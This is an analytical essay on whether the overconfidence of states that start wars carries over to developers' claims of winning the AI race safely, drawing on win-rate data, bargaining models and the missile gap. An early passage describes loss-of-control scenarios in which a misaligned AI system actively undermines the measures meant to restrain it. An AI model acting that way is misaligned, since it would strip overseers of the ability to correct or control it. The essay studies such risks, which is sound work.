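# Structural differences between wars and AI development races

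## The inference from wars to the AI race, and how to test it

The AI race is the competition among companies and states to be first with the most capable AI systems. The American contenders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most competent people, or superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than that. Washington treats the race mainly as one between countries. The White House's AI Action Plan makes "dominance in this global race" its primary goal, as *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) notes. Whether China is in the same race is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds little public evidence that China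 is trying to reach superintelligence first. It adds that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which a country determined to win would be unlikely to do. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) also questions how real the race is. The race among companies is easier to see, because the leading labs swap places in the capability rankings from month to month.

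The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), this can happen if people passively give control away or if a system actively undermines the measures meant to restrain it. A misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might undermine those measures. According to the safety report, AI systems as of February 2026 lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. The Singapore document of August 2026 cites evidence that systems already use limited forms of these capabilities in some scenarios, but it cites no evidence that they could cause a full loss of control.

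Some people who want their side to win the race argue that winning would also make AI safer. Jay Clayton, whom President Trump named in October 2026 to head a White House task force on AI, said that being first "will better enable us to address those risks", according to NDTV's *Trump Names National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton*. One reply is that leaders who start wars are often too sure of winning, so perhaps listeners should distrust leaders who are sure they can win the AI race safely.

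### The inference in steps

Written out, the inference runs as follows.

1. Initiators, the states that begin the fighting in a war, often show overconfidence: their leaders give victory a higher probability than the record or the evidence supports.
2. Five causes produce this overconfidence: hidden information, motivated belief, selection, lopsided incentives and weak feedback.
3. The same causes act on the companies and governments in the AI race.
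4. So when a developer or an official claims that their side can win the race safely, that claim is probably overconfident too.
5. So a listener should discount the claim, giving it less weight than an informed person's confidence would normally deserve.

Step 1 starts from Johnson's observation in *Overconfidence and War* that opponents rarely go to war without thinking they can win, and one side must be wrong. Step 3 is the one that can fail. Without it, the argument rests only on a resemblance between wars and AI development, which differ in large and obvious ways.

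No published work appears to test this inference directly. It combines two separate literatures, one on why states start wars they lose and the other on the dangers of racing to build AI. Rendall and colleagues come closest. They warn that two countries with advanced AI might go to war, each believing its chances are good, and they compare the technology industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which interested groups exaggerated foreign threats. But their argument is about misjudging the chances of winning a war, and the inference depends on misjudging the chances of winning the AI race. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) warns against "mistaken sprints" for new military technologies. That error is nearly the opposite of the one made by states that start wars they lose, because it comes from overestimating a rival. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international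 security, and the risk of war* discusses the false hopes of quick victory in Iraq and Ukraine, but it applies them to future wars rather than to AI developers' forecasts.

### What a claim to win safely contains

Anyone who claims that their side can win safely makes three claims at once: it will get there first, it will keep control of the system, and it will gain a lasting benefit from having been first. The probability of the whole is a product (the upright bar means "given that"):

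P(winning safely) = P(first) × P(control | first) × P(lasting benefit | first and in control)

Someone who gives each factor 80% should give the whole only 51%. Confidence about one part easily passes for confidence about all three.

A war leader's claim has similar parts: the army will win, the country will be able to bear the burden, and the result will last. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows that some parts can be true when others are false. The invasion quickly overthrew Saddam Hussein, but the easy aftermath that officials had assumed did not follow.

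The first two parts of the AI claim are easy to confuse, and an analogy from a post on the AI Impacts blog helps separate them. Several cities are each rushing to haul a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies do the same. Nobody knows whether a given horse holds treasure or enemy soldiers, and getting it inside first doesn't determine which.

There is still a serious argument that being first helps with control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay urged the United States to compete fiercely, argued that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it for safety work when the dangerous stage arrives. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, also argues for gaining a lead over China first and then working on safety, in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. If they are right, P(control | first) is higher for a competitor with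 a big lead than for one with a rival close behind. Rendall and colleagues object that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so the effort to gain the lead sacrifices the caution that the lead was supposed to allow. They also doubt that a government which has shown little concern for alignment would use its lead for safety. Bauschard (2026) raises a separate doubt about the third part in *The Race to What?*, asking how a marginal advantage in frontier models turns into military domination when energy, manufacturing and alliances also count. The strongest version of the third part requires a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals permanently.

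A claim that a country must win is different from a claim that it can win safely. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, has called for accepting that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. A person can compare risks this way without being overconfident. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives an example in which military leaders might see a 10% chance of losing control if they give their weapons more autonomy, and a 99% chance of losing a war if they hold back. If going ahead would remove the danger of defeat, it has the lower expected loss as long as loss of control is less than about ten times as bad as defeat (0.99 ÷ 0.10 = 9.9). The inference still matters because it affects the 10% estimate. If the true figure is 30%, the limit drops to 3.3 times.

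### Five sources of overconfidence

Hidden information is the source that doesn't require anyone to reason badly. Two poker players, one holding three kings and the other three aces, can both have good reason to raise because neither sees the other's cards. In war, this produces mutual optimism, in which both sides expect to do well from fighting and at least one is wrong. A commentary from RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that faulty information is one explanation of war open to scholars who assume leaders are rational, though it argues that leaders are not so rational.

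Motivated belief is the habit of believing what one would like to be true. For example, a couple who have paid for a garden wedding find reasons to trust a sunny forecast. Johnson applies to states the psychological concept of positive illusions, which are exaggerated ideas of one's virtue, control over events and future prospects. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) presents a model in which people who overrate their capability can benefit from doing so under plausible conditions.

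Selection can make a group overconfident even when nobody's judgment is distorted. Most people who open a restaurant expect it to do well, and many who doubted their chances never opened one, so a survey of owners finds more optimism than a survey of everyone who considered the idea. Suppose five companies each make an honest estimate of the chance of keeping control of a new system. The true chance is 70%, and their estimates are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. If only a company with an estimate above 85% goes ahead, that company is 20 points too confident, even though the five estimates average 70%. Rendall and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 survey by Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. The more projects there are, the further the most optimistic estimate is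 likely to be above the average. Selection also favors actors who believe the prize is attainable. In the formal model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), states that are certain superintelligence is achievable have more reason to race, while moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which a pause is rational.

Incentives are lopsided when a speaker is rewarded for sounding sure and other people bear much of the harm if the speaker is wrong. For example, a builder who promises a new kitchen in four weeks gets the job, and the customer has to manage without one until week ten. In the AI race, the reward can be lighter regulation. Arbel and Tokson quote the leader of a technology trade organisation who supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules as "important in the race against China". Such incentives may change only what people say and not their private estimates,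 but this makes little difference to a listener who has only the statement to go on.

The last source is weak feedback. Generals rarely get enough of it to learn how well they judge their chances. If a general gives himself a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses, he may have judged badly or had bad luck, and only a long run of such forecasts would show which, as *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) explains. That study collected more than 60,000 probability judgments from nearly 2,000 national security officials. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 58% of the time. Two minutes of training reduced the overconfidence significantly, so practice seems to be part of what officials lack. However, these were quick survey answers, mostly about current facts, and earlier work by Mandel and Barnes found underconfidence in 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence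 analysts.

### How much a confident statement tells us

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. Here the evidence is that a leader sounds confident:

P(success | confident) = P(success) × P(confident | success) ÷ P(confident)

The prior, P(success), is the starting probability. It usually comes from a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster considers comparable. P(confident) is the share of all leaders, eventual winners and losers alike, who sound confident.

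Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 200 leaders will succeed and 100 will fail, so the prior probability of success is 50%. If 95% of those who will succeed sound confident, and so do 80% of those who will fail, then 95 + 80 = 175 leaders sound confident. Of these, 95 succeed, which is about 54%, so a confident statement raises the estimate by four points. If the rates are instead 90% and 30%, then 90 + 30 = 120 leaders sound confident, 90 of them succeed, and the estimate rises to 75%.

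Future winners are about equally confident in both versions. The result changes with the number of future losers who sound just as confident, and all five sources tend to raise that number. Selection can raise it to include all of them. If nobody goes ahead without sounding sure, everyone we observe sounds sure, and we can't learn anything from the statement about who will win.

Discounting a confident leader's claim therefore means staying near the prior, not concluding that the leader will fail. Confidence would count against success only if future losers sounded sure more often than future winners, and step 1 does not establish that. Doubt can be more informative than confidence. With the rates of 95% for future winners and 80% for future losers, only 25 of the 200 leaders sound unsure, and 5 of those succeed, so an admission of doubt lowers the estimated chance of success from 50% to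 20%.

The prior matters as much as the rates. If only 40 of the 200 leaders will succeed, the prior is 20%. Uninformative confidence then raises the estimate to 23% and informative confidence raises it to 43%, so failure remains more likely than success even after a fairly trustworthy statement.

### The test for each difference

A difference between wars and the AI race therefore weakens the inference if it removes a source of overconfidence, because confident statements then separate winners from losers better. It also weakens the inference if it makes it easier to win safely, because the prior then goes up. It strengthens the inference if it adds a source of overconfidence or makes it harder to win safely. The points about difficulty assume that speakers do not fully adjust to it, because a developer who lowers their estimate to match a harder task is not overconfident.

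A single difference can strengthen the inference in one way and weaken it in another, so each effect needs its own estimate. For example, intelligence services can count planes and missiles, but AI capability, as Rendall and colleagues point out, is hard to count, and the available assessments of it are imprecise and often wrong. Under the test, this difference adds hidden information, because a company or government can misjudge both its rival's position and its own. It also weakens feedback, since a wrong estimate of a lead may go unnoticed for a long time. Both effects strengthen the inference, though perhaps not by much, because morale and skill also decide wars and generals have never been able to count them.

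## What is known about overconfidence in those who start wars

Step 1 of the inference is that initiators are often overconfident. Testing this directly would require collecting the odds that leaders gave themselves before many wars and comparing those odds with the results. This is hard because major wars are rare, officials seldom put numbers on their judgments, and governments classify the judgments that matter most, as *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* points out. Researchers have therefore had to rely on indirect evidence from games, counts of who won past wars, and tests of how well officials judge probabilities on other subjects.

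### A wargame about diamonds

Positive illusions, the exaggerated ideas about oneself that Johnson applies to states, are common among mentally healthy people. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) summarizes the research and reports that people overrate themselves but show no such bias when they judge third parties. A leader with this bias would see a rival's army roughly as it is but overestimate their own. Groups and organizations seem to make this bias worse.

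Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2006), in *Overconfidence in wargames*, looked for a link between this kind of confidence and aggression. They had 200 people play a six-round game in pairs, with each player leading an imaginary country in a dispute over diamonds. Beforehand, the players predicted where they would rank among all 200. The researchers got complete data from 186 players.

The players predicted an average rank of 72. Accurate predictions would have averaged about 100, so the players as a group placed themselves nearly 30 places too high. Those who ranked themselves higher did slightly worse (a correlation of −0.16), but self-rankings accounted for less than 3% of the variation in results.

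The result closest to step 1 is also the weakest. Players who attacked without provocation had ranked themselves higher than players who did not, with a p-value of 0.049. If confidence and unprovoked attacks were unrelated, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in 4.9% of such experiments, just under the conventional 5% cutoff for significance. The difference was not significant when the researchers analyzed men and women separately. Men were both more overconfident and more likely to attack, so some other difference between the sexes might explain the link. But splitting a sample makes a real effect harder to detect, so the separate results don't show that the link is false.

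### How often initiators win

Those who started wars have lost between a quarter and a half of them since 1500, and a majority since 1945, according to the introduction to a paper by Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman that is mainly about a simulation. The paper's references for these figures lead back to two counts.

The older study, Wang and Ray (1994), covers 105 wars involving great powers since 1495. Lindley and Schildkraut's *Is War Rational?* reports its finding that initiators won 56%, 52%, 53%, 74% and 67% of the wars in five successive centuries. Initiators therefore failed to win between 26% and 48% of wars, depending on the century, which matches "a quarter to a half" if every war they did not win counts as a loss.

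The other count, Lindley and Schildkraut's own, covers 79 wars between states from 1815 to 1991, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Initiators won 55% of them. They won 73% of the wars up to 1900, 43% of those after 1900, and 33% of the 23 after 1945.

Initiators lost 9 of the 23 wars after 1945, or 39%, which is not a majority. Another 28% ended in a draw, a compromise or something unclear. Lindley and Schildkraut at one point give a 67% loss rate since 1945, but that figure counts every war without a victory as a defeat, and the "majority" in the later paper seems to rest on the same choice. An initiator who expected to win may well be disappointed by a draw, but has made a much smaller error than one who was defeated. The sample is also small, so different outcomes in three of the wars could have moved the win rate by 13 percentage points.

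Who started a war is often disputed too. Lindley and Schildkraut used two databases that define the initiator differently. In Correlates of War, it is the side that made the first attack in strength, while in Militarized Interstate Disputes, it is the state that took the first military action of any kind. The two databases list different initiators for 22 of the 79 wars. Under the second definition, Poland started World War II and, according to Lindley and Schildkraut's *Technical Appendix*, Ethiopia started its 1935 war with Italy. To avoid such results, they mostly count the state that wanted to overturn the status quo as the initiator. If both sides wanted change, they count the side that made the first attack in strength.

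The databases also disagree about what a win is. With the same initiators, Correlates of War records 48 wins and Militarized Interstate Disputes only 39, although both record 24 losses. The second is quicker to call an outcome a stalemate. Lindley and Schildkraut calculated the initiators' win rate under each combination of rules:

| Who counts as the initiator | Source for the outcome | All wars | Up to 1900 | After 1900 |
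|---|---|---|---|---|
| State seeking to change the status quo | Average of both databases | 55% | 73% | 43% |
| First attack in strength | Correlates of War | 62% | 75% | 53% |
| First attack in strength | Militarized Interstate Disputes | 50% | 66% | 38% |
| First military action | Correlates of War | 54% | 69% | 43% |
| First military action | Militarized Interstate Disputes | 46% | 56% | 38% |

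Initiators' overall win rate ranges from 46% to 62% depending on the coding rules, so whether they win most of their wars or fewer than half depends on which rules are used. The decline after 1900 appears under every combination of coding rules and is better supported than any single percentage. But it may not hold for great powers, whose win rate in Wang and Ray's count was higher in the last two centuries than in the three before.

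A stricter definition of winning changes the initiators' success rate more than any of these rules. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow compiled a list of all wars since 1648 that involved at least one great or rising power, described in *Data set and findings* (Lebow 2012). The *Introduction* to his book *Why Nations Still Fight* (Lebow 2025) reports that initiators won about half of these wars militarily but achieved their political goals in only about a quarter. The lower figure is the better comparison for a claim that someone can win the AI race safely, because winning safely also requires a benefit that lasts after the race is over.

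Military and economic strength helped initiators less than one might expect. Lindley and Schildkraut measured strength by combining military spending, troop numbers, energy use, iron and steel production, and population. Initiators at least three times as strong as their targets won 62% of their wars, and the rest won about half. Initiators who were stronger by a smaller margin did slightly worse than those who were weaker than their targets. So a leader who carefully compared the two sides' resources would still have known rather little about who would win. Some initiators who lost may have misjudged their chances for this reason rather than from vanity or wishful thinking.

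### Why losing does not prove overconfidence

A single defeat can be bad luck, and even a low win rate shows overconfidence only if leaders estimated their chances as higher. Historical counts record the results of wars but not these estimates. Initiators after 1945 had a 33% win rate, so if they gave themselves a 70% chance on average, they were 37 points too confident. If they estimated 33%, they judged their odds well, even if their decisions to fight look odd.

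Attacking with poor odds can also make sense. Suppose victory is worth 10 units to a leader, fighting does 3 units of damage whoever wins, and staying at peace is worth 0. The expected value of attacking is 10p − 3, where p is the probability of victory, so it is positive whenever p is above 30%. A leader who attacks with a 40% chance of victory expects to lose but isn't overconfident. Other leaders hope to gain something from a war they don't expect to win. Many historians think that Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, attacked Israel in 1973 knowing that he could not win militarily and hoping that international pressure would return the land Egypt had lost in 1967.

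Lindley and Schildkraut respond to the Sadat case by saying that he would have preferred to win the territory back by force, and that they know of nobody who argues that initiators have come to prefer losing. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a leader can prefer victory, think it unlikely and attack anyway.

They also use "miscalculation" more broadly than "overconfidence". Under their definition, a leader who makes the best possible use of imperfect information has still miscalculated if the war turns out badly. They acknowledge that bad luck explains some defeats but argue that initiators would not keep having bad luck for a century. That argument is reasonable, but something other than luck could also lower the win rate without any change in leaders' judgment. A target that expects to lose can give in before the fighting starts, and then no war enters the database. If weak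 targets gave in more often after 1900, the remaining wars would be harder, and initiators would win a smaller share of them.

Still, the decline suggests overconfidence more than anything else in the record. Leaders who noticed that wars were becoming harder to win should have started fewer of them or chosen them more carefully. Lindley and Schildkraut found no fall in the rate at which states started wars and concluded that states are not learning. *War Initiation and Selection by Consequences* (Nevin, 1996) offers some evidence against this. It found that between 1495 and 1990, states started more wars after a series of wins and fewer after a series of losses, and that they waited longer after a loss. States may therefore learn from their own defeats but take little notice of other countries', which would be enough to keep the overall rate from falling.

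Lebow studied 88 uses of armed force between states since 1945 and found that leaders had miscalculated in nearly three-quarters of them. In his account, leaders often ignored information that should have warned them, or never seriously weighed what they stood to lose and gain. If he is right, many of these leaders were overconfident, not just unlucky.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the three-quarters figure. First, researchers usually know how a decision turned out when they judge it, and a failure makes the earlier warnings look clearer than they were. Second, Lebow deliberately leaves out miscalculations that kept the peace, such as an exaggerated fear of the enemy's strength, so leaders as a whole might be timid about as often as they are rash. Step 1 could still be true in that case, because it concerns only those who attacked, but their overconfidence would then come from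 selection rather than a general bias toward optimism.

### How well officials judge probabilities

The survey in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* is the largest public collection of probability estimates by security officials. Its 1,894 participants, who made 63,130 judgments, were attending four defense colleges and training programs in Canada, Europe and the United States. Most groups had participation rates above 90%, which limits self-selection bias.

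The study's main result comes from the 50,408 judgments that officials gave as percentages. Statements they rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time (58% in the study's introduction). When officials were completely certain, choosing 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The pattern was the same for soldiers and civilians, for men and women, and for Americans and others.

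The study also measured each person's accuracy with a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the statement was true, 0 if it was false). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.280. The officials had some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but they were so overconfident that 68% of them would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

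The odds people give also depend on how a question is worded. The survey asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. People may find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. If so, a leader who asks advisers "Will we win?" will hear higher odds of winning than one who asks "Will we lose?", even when the advisers know the same facts. A developer who considers only the chance of keeping control may overestimate it for the same reason.

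The officials were even more overconfident on the survey's questions about future events than on those about current facts, though this may be because the forecasting questions were harder.

By contrast, Mandel and Barnes found that Canadian analysts were underconfident in their forecasts. Events that the analysts thought likely happened more often than their stated probabilities implied. All 1,514 forecasts came from one office, which covered the Middle East, so they are weak evidence about security officials in general. But the analysts made them as part of their real work, while the survey measured first impressions. Some scholars also think that intelligence agencies discourage analysts from taking risks with their judgments.

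Smaller studies give mixed results. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation from American intelligence reports and found that they were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner looked at 99 forecasts by American analysts and found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

So security professionals are not always overconfident, and careful written analysis may remove much of the problem. Whether it helps depends on whether leaders use it when they decide. Senior members of the George W. Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq, and relied on intuition in assuming that the aftermath would be easy. The survey is probably a better guide to intuitive decisions like this than the Canadian forecasts are.

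### How errors multiply in a joint claim

Errors in the parts of a claim can produce a larger error in the whole. Suppose a developer gives itself a 90% chance of being first and a 90% chance of keeping control. If the two are independent, meaning that success in one doesn't change the chance of the other, the chance of both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If the actual chance of each is 57%, as it was for statements that officials rated 90% likely, the chance of both is 0.57 × 0.57, or about 32%, so an error of 33 points in each part becomes an error of almost 49 points in the joint claim. If the claim also includes a lasting benefit, with the same odds, the two results become 73% and 19%.

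This is an illustration, not a forecast. The 57% comes from officials' answers to questions such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Easier or harder questions would have produced a different figure. Nobody has a comparable record of AI developers' predictions about whether they will keep control of a new kind of system.

The parts may also not be independent, since a lead could help with safety or come from neglecting it. If two events each have a 57% chance, the chance that both happen can be anywhere from 14% to 57%, depending on how they are linked.

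### How far the evidence supports step 1

The case for overconfidence is strongest for wars after 1945, of which initiators won about a third. If they were not overconfident, they attacked despite giving themselves, on average, about a one-in-three chance of victory. Some leaders probably did, but it is hard to believe that most did, given how destructive war is. If the 28% of wars without a clear winner all counted as successes, initiators would have succeeded in 61% of wars, and they would have been overconfident only if their average estimate was higher than that.

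There is much less evidence from the nineteenth century that leaders who start wars are often too sure of winning. Initiators won 73% of their wars up to 1900, so they could have been fairly sure of winning and also right. The claim is therefore a reasonable reading of the recent record but doubtful as a general law of war.

There is little evidence that initiators are more overconfident than leaders who stay at peace. Only the wargame compared attackers with people who did not attack, and its result was barely statistically significant. The inference doesn't depend on that comparison, because selection alone would make attackers too confident as a group even if leaders in general judged their chances well. But without stronger evidence on the comparison, we can't use the evidence from war to estimate how much to discount a confident claim.

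## An opposing army in Ukraine, and none in the missile gap

Anyone forecasting a war must account for an enemy who wants the forecast to fail. Unlike bad weather, an enemy general is a strategic opponent, who anticipates your choices and adapts to them. Competitors in the AI race have not sent armies against each other, which is probably the most obvious objection to comparing the race with a war.

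### Russia's plan for Kyiv

Russia planned to overrun Ukraine in ten days and occupy it in time for annexation by August 2022, according to *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022). The paper draws on captured Russian orders and Ukrainian general staff records. Russia may have planned to take Kyiv even faster. Within days of the invasion on 24 February, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti accidentally released a statement of Putin's goals. According to *The First Phase of the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), a paper from the Oxford research center CCW, Russia seems to have intended to secure Kyiv in two days and proclaim a new world order on 26 February.

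Russia's planners had some grounds for confidence. North of Kyiv, Russian forces had a twelve-to-one advantage. Overall, Russia had 2,433 artillery guns to Ukraine's 1,176, and 3,547 rocket launchers to Ukraine's 1,680. Surveys used by the FSB, Russia's security service, described Ukrainians as largely apathetic about politics and distrustful of their leaders. The planners assumed that once they removed the government and controlled heating, electricity and finance, most people would go along. General Valery Gerasimov, the head of the armed forces, assured them that the army was strong enough.

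But the Ukrainians had already dispersed their arsenals, aircraft and air defenses. The Russians hit 75% of the fixed defense sites in the first 48 hours and still missed much of what they needed to destroy. Massed fire from two Ukrainian artillery brigades then weakened the advance on Kyiv. The Russians had no fallback plan, and their position got worse as Ukraine mobilized. Zabrodskyi and colleagues date the battle for Kyiv from 28 February to 2 April, by which time Russian troops had retreated from the area.

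The planners misjudged Ukraine's resolve as well as its strength. In RSIS's *The War Puzzle Revisited* (2023), Johnson adds that they underestimated international sanctions and NATO's support for Ukraine. The surveys were a poor guide to resolve because people who distrust their government may still fight an invader.

Some of Russia's errors were about its own army. CSIS's *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine* lists poor planning, logistical problems and low combat readiness among the causes of its failures. The secrecy that helped fool the Ukrainians also left Russian units unprepared to carry out the plan, and the army's culture encouraged dishonest reports. A company can make mistakes like these about itself without an enemy, but an enemy exposes them quickly. Within six weeks, it was clear that the plan to take Kyiv had failed.

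Zabrodskyi and colleagues ask readers to treat their report as testimony. Two of them took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions, and much of their data is secret, so although Russia clearly failed, outsiders can't check how much of the failure was due to Ukrainian skill.

### Why the two sides could not compare notes

War is wasteful, so two states that agreed on how it would end could agree to the same division of land or power without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states so often fight instead. He imagines two states dividing $100. Either can choose war, which costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of taking everything. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if both are certain they will win, each values war at 100 − 20 = $80, and no division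 of $100 gives $80 to both.

This can be written as a general condition. Let p be the chance of victory that the first state gives itself, r the chance that the second gives itself, and c₁ and c₂ their costs of war as shares of the prize. If neither state has a taste for gambling, a peaceful division that both will accept exists only when

p + r − 1 ≤ c₁ + c₂

The left side measures mutual optimism, the amount by which the two chances add up to more than 100%. In the $100 example, the costs total 40% of the prize, so both states could give themselves a 70% chance of winning and still find one acceptable division, an even split. Because war is costly, states can be fairly overconfident and still have a division both would accept. The disputes that do end in war will therefore tend to be those with the most overconfidence, which is another selection effect.

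Fearon's main point is that hidden information can't explain war by itself, because states could share what they know. But each has an incentive to misrepresent it, since a state can get better terms by exaggerating its strength or do better in battle by concealing it. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian weaknesses, and it knew better than any outsider, except perhaps its British allies, how well its reformed army could fight. Revealing this might have won concessions, but it would also have helped Russia prepare. Japan attacked and won, so the overconfident side in this war was the one that was attacked.

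States have the same problem when they try to communicate resolve. On 18 July 1914 the German foreign secretary wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg" over Austria's plans for Serbia. Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures. The warning had little effect in Berlin, because Russia would have said the same thing if it were bluffing. An AI company likewise has reason to tell investors that it is ahead whether or not it is. Its spending on data centers is better evidence of what it believes, because bluffing that way is expensive.

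### Whether rational opponents can both be optimistic

Fearon's account leaves a puzzle, because if an opponent who knows things you don't is willing to fight, that is a sign that you have overrated your chances. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) illustrates this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, nothing happens.

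Rational players never play, however good their own numbers are. Suppose Alice and Bob would each play only with a 4, 5 or 6. Alice's 4 could then only tie or lose, so she should refuse with a 4, and so should Bob. Once neither plays with less than a 5, a 5 can only tie or lose, so they should refuse with that too. That leaves the 6, which can only tie with another 6, so both players would pay the fee for nothing. Fey and Ramsay prove that the same holds for war if both sides know it is wasteful and either can choose a settlement instead. They find that it also holds for some leaders who are not fully rational, such as those who take information at face value.

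Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), reply that this assumes the conclusion, because it lets one side impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. In the standard model they defend, one state makes an offer and the other accepts it or goes to war. Only the second state knows whether it is strong or weak.

Suppose, using invented numbers for this model, that a strong opponent would win a war 80% of the time and a weak one 30%, and that each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting. A strong opponent will then settle for 70% of the prize and a weak one for 20%. The first state can ensure peace by offering 70% and keeping 30%. If it offers 20%, it keeps 80% when the opponent is weak, but gets a war worth only 20 − 10 = 10% to it when the opponent is strong. Even if it thinks there is a 70% chance that the opponent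 is strong, the low offer is worth 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 10 = 31% on average, slightly more than the 30% it could keep for certain. So it makes the low offer, and a strong opponent goes to war.

Slantchev and Tarar call a state optimistic whenever it would take this gamble. But the state in the example gives itself only a 35% chance of winning a war (0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 20), and that estimate is correct. Every war is against a strong opponent, where its chance is 20%. A historian who compared only the wars with what the state believed before making its offer would therefore find it 15 points too confident. Once the opponent has refused, the state knows it faces a strong one, and Fey and Ramsay object that nobody is optimistic when the war begins. *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) adds that when either side can start a war alone, war can occur without mutual optimism,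 and mutual optimism can occur without war.

The disagreement depends largely on whether the side that wants peace can always get it. In February 2022, Ukraine could have had peace only on terms close to surrender, so Slantchev and Tarar's assumption fits that case better. Their assumption also fits the AI race better, because a company that stops its own work doesn't stop anyone else's.

Fey and Ramsay's reasoning about evidence still applies to AI developers. When well-informed rivals spend heavily, each company should lower its estimate of its own chance of finishing first. If three companies each give themselves a 50% chance, their estimates add up to 150%, so at least one is too high. But joining the race at poor odds doesn't by itself show overconfidence, any more than attacking at poor odds does.

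### The missile gap

Soviet advances in rocketry and space flight in 1957 led many Americans to fear that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. The two countries were competing to build them but not fighting each other. According to the *National Intelligence Estimate* in the State Department's archive, the Soviets would probably have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. Air Force intelligence expected a number near the top of that range. The columnist Joseph Alsop wrote in 1959 that the Soviets might have 1,500 by 1963, when the United States would have 130.

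The actual number was four, including prototypes, according to Military Wiki. A wiki is a weak source for an exact count, but the declassified record supports the general picture. In a September 1961 estimate published by the State Department, the intelligence agencies reported that the Soviet ability to attack the United States lay mainly in bombers and submarines "rather than in a large ICBM force". If the figure of four is right, the forecast was 35 to 50 times too high. The Soviets built a force of the predicted size about three years later than forecast. A later estimate, also published by the State Department, gives 205 to 235 operational launchers for mid-1964.

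Several of the five sources of overconfidence appear here, but they produced an exaggerated fear of the rival. The Soviets hid their program while their propaganda cultivated an image of great missile strength, which is the misrepresentation that Fearon describes. Some Americans also had incentives to exaggerate Soviet strength. John F. Kennedy used the gap in his 1958 Senate re-election campaign, and the Air Force had a better case for buying missiles if it expected the Soviets to have many. A CIA paper, *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968), attributes the error partly to comparing what the Soviets might be able to build with what the United States planned to build. This makes a rival look stronger because countries can usually build more than they intend to. According to an internal CIA history (1975), the agencies disagreed about how many missiles the Soviets intended to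 deploy and how fast. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because British analysts estimated the Soviet ICBM force more accurately from much the same raw intelligence.

The error also took about four years to correct, compared with less than six weeks at Kyiv. American spy planes found few missiles, but General Curtis LeMay argued that the rest were in areas the planes had not photographed. Someone who reasons this way can keep believing in the gap until every area has been photographed. Better evidence, including satellite photographs, settled the matter. The September 1961 revision, NIE 11–8/1–61 in the State Department's archive, cites the first positive identification of Soviet long-range missile complexes.

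The Allied fear of a German atomic bomb followed a similar course. Refugee physicists in Britain and America knew that German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, and they urged their governments to get the bomb before Hitler did. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time for the war, and the German project stayed small. The Allies weren't confident of this until late 1944, when an American scientific mission examined papers captured in Strasbourg. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project when he heard there was no German bomb to race against. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the United States tested its first bomb in July 1945.

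Racers can also underestimate each other, so two famous false alarms don't prove that they usually overestimate. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, several years before the date the CIA thought most likely. Together, the cases show that without a battle, an error in either direction can last for years.

### A race in which nobody shoots back

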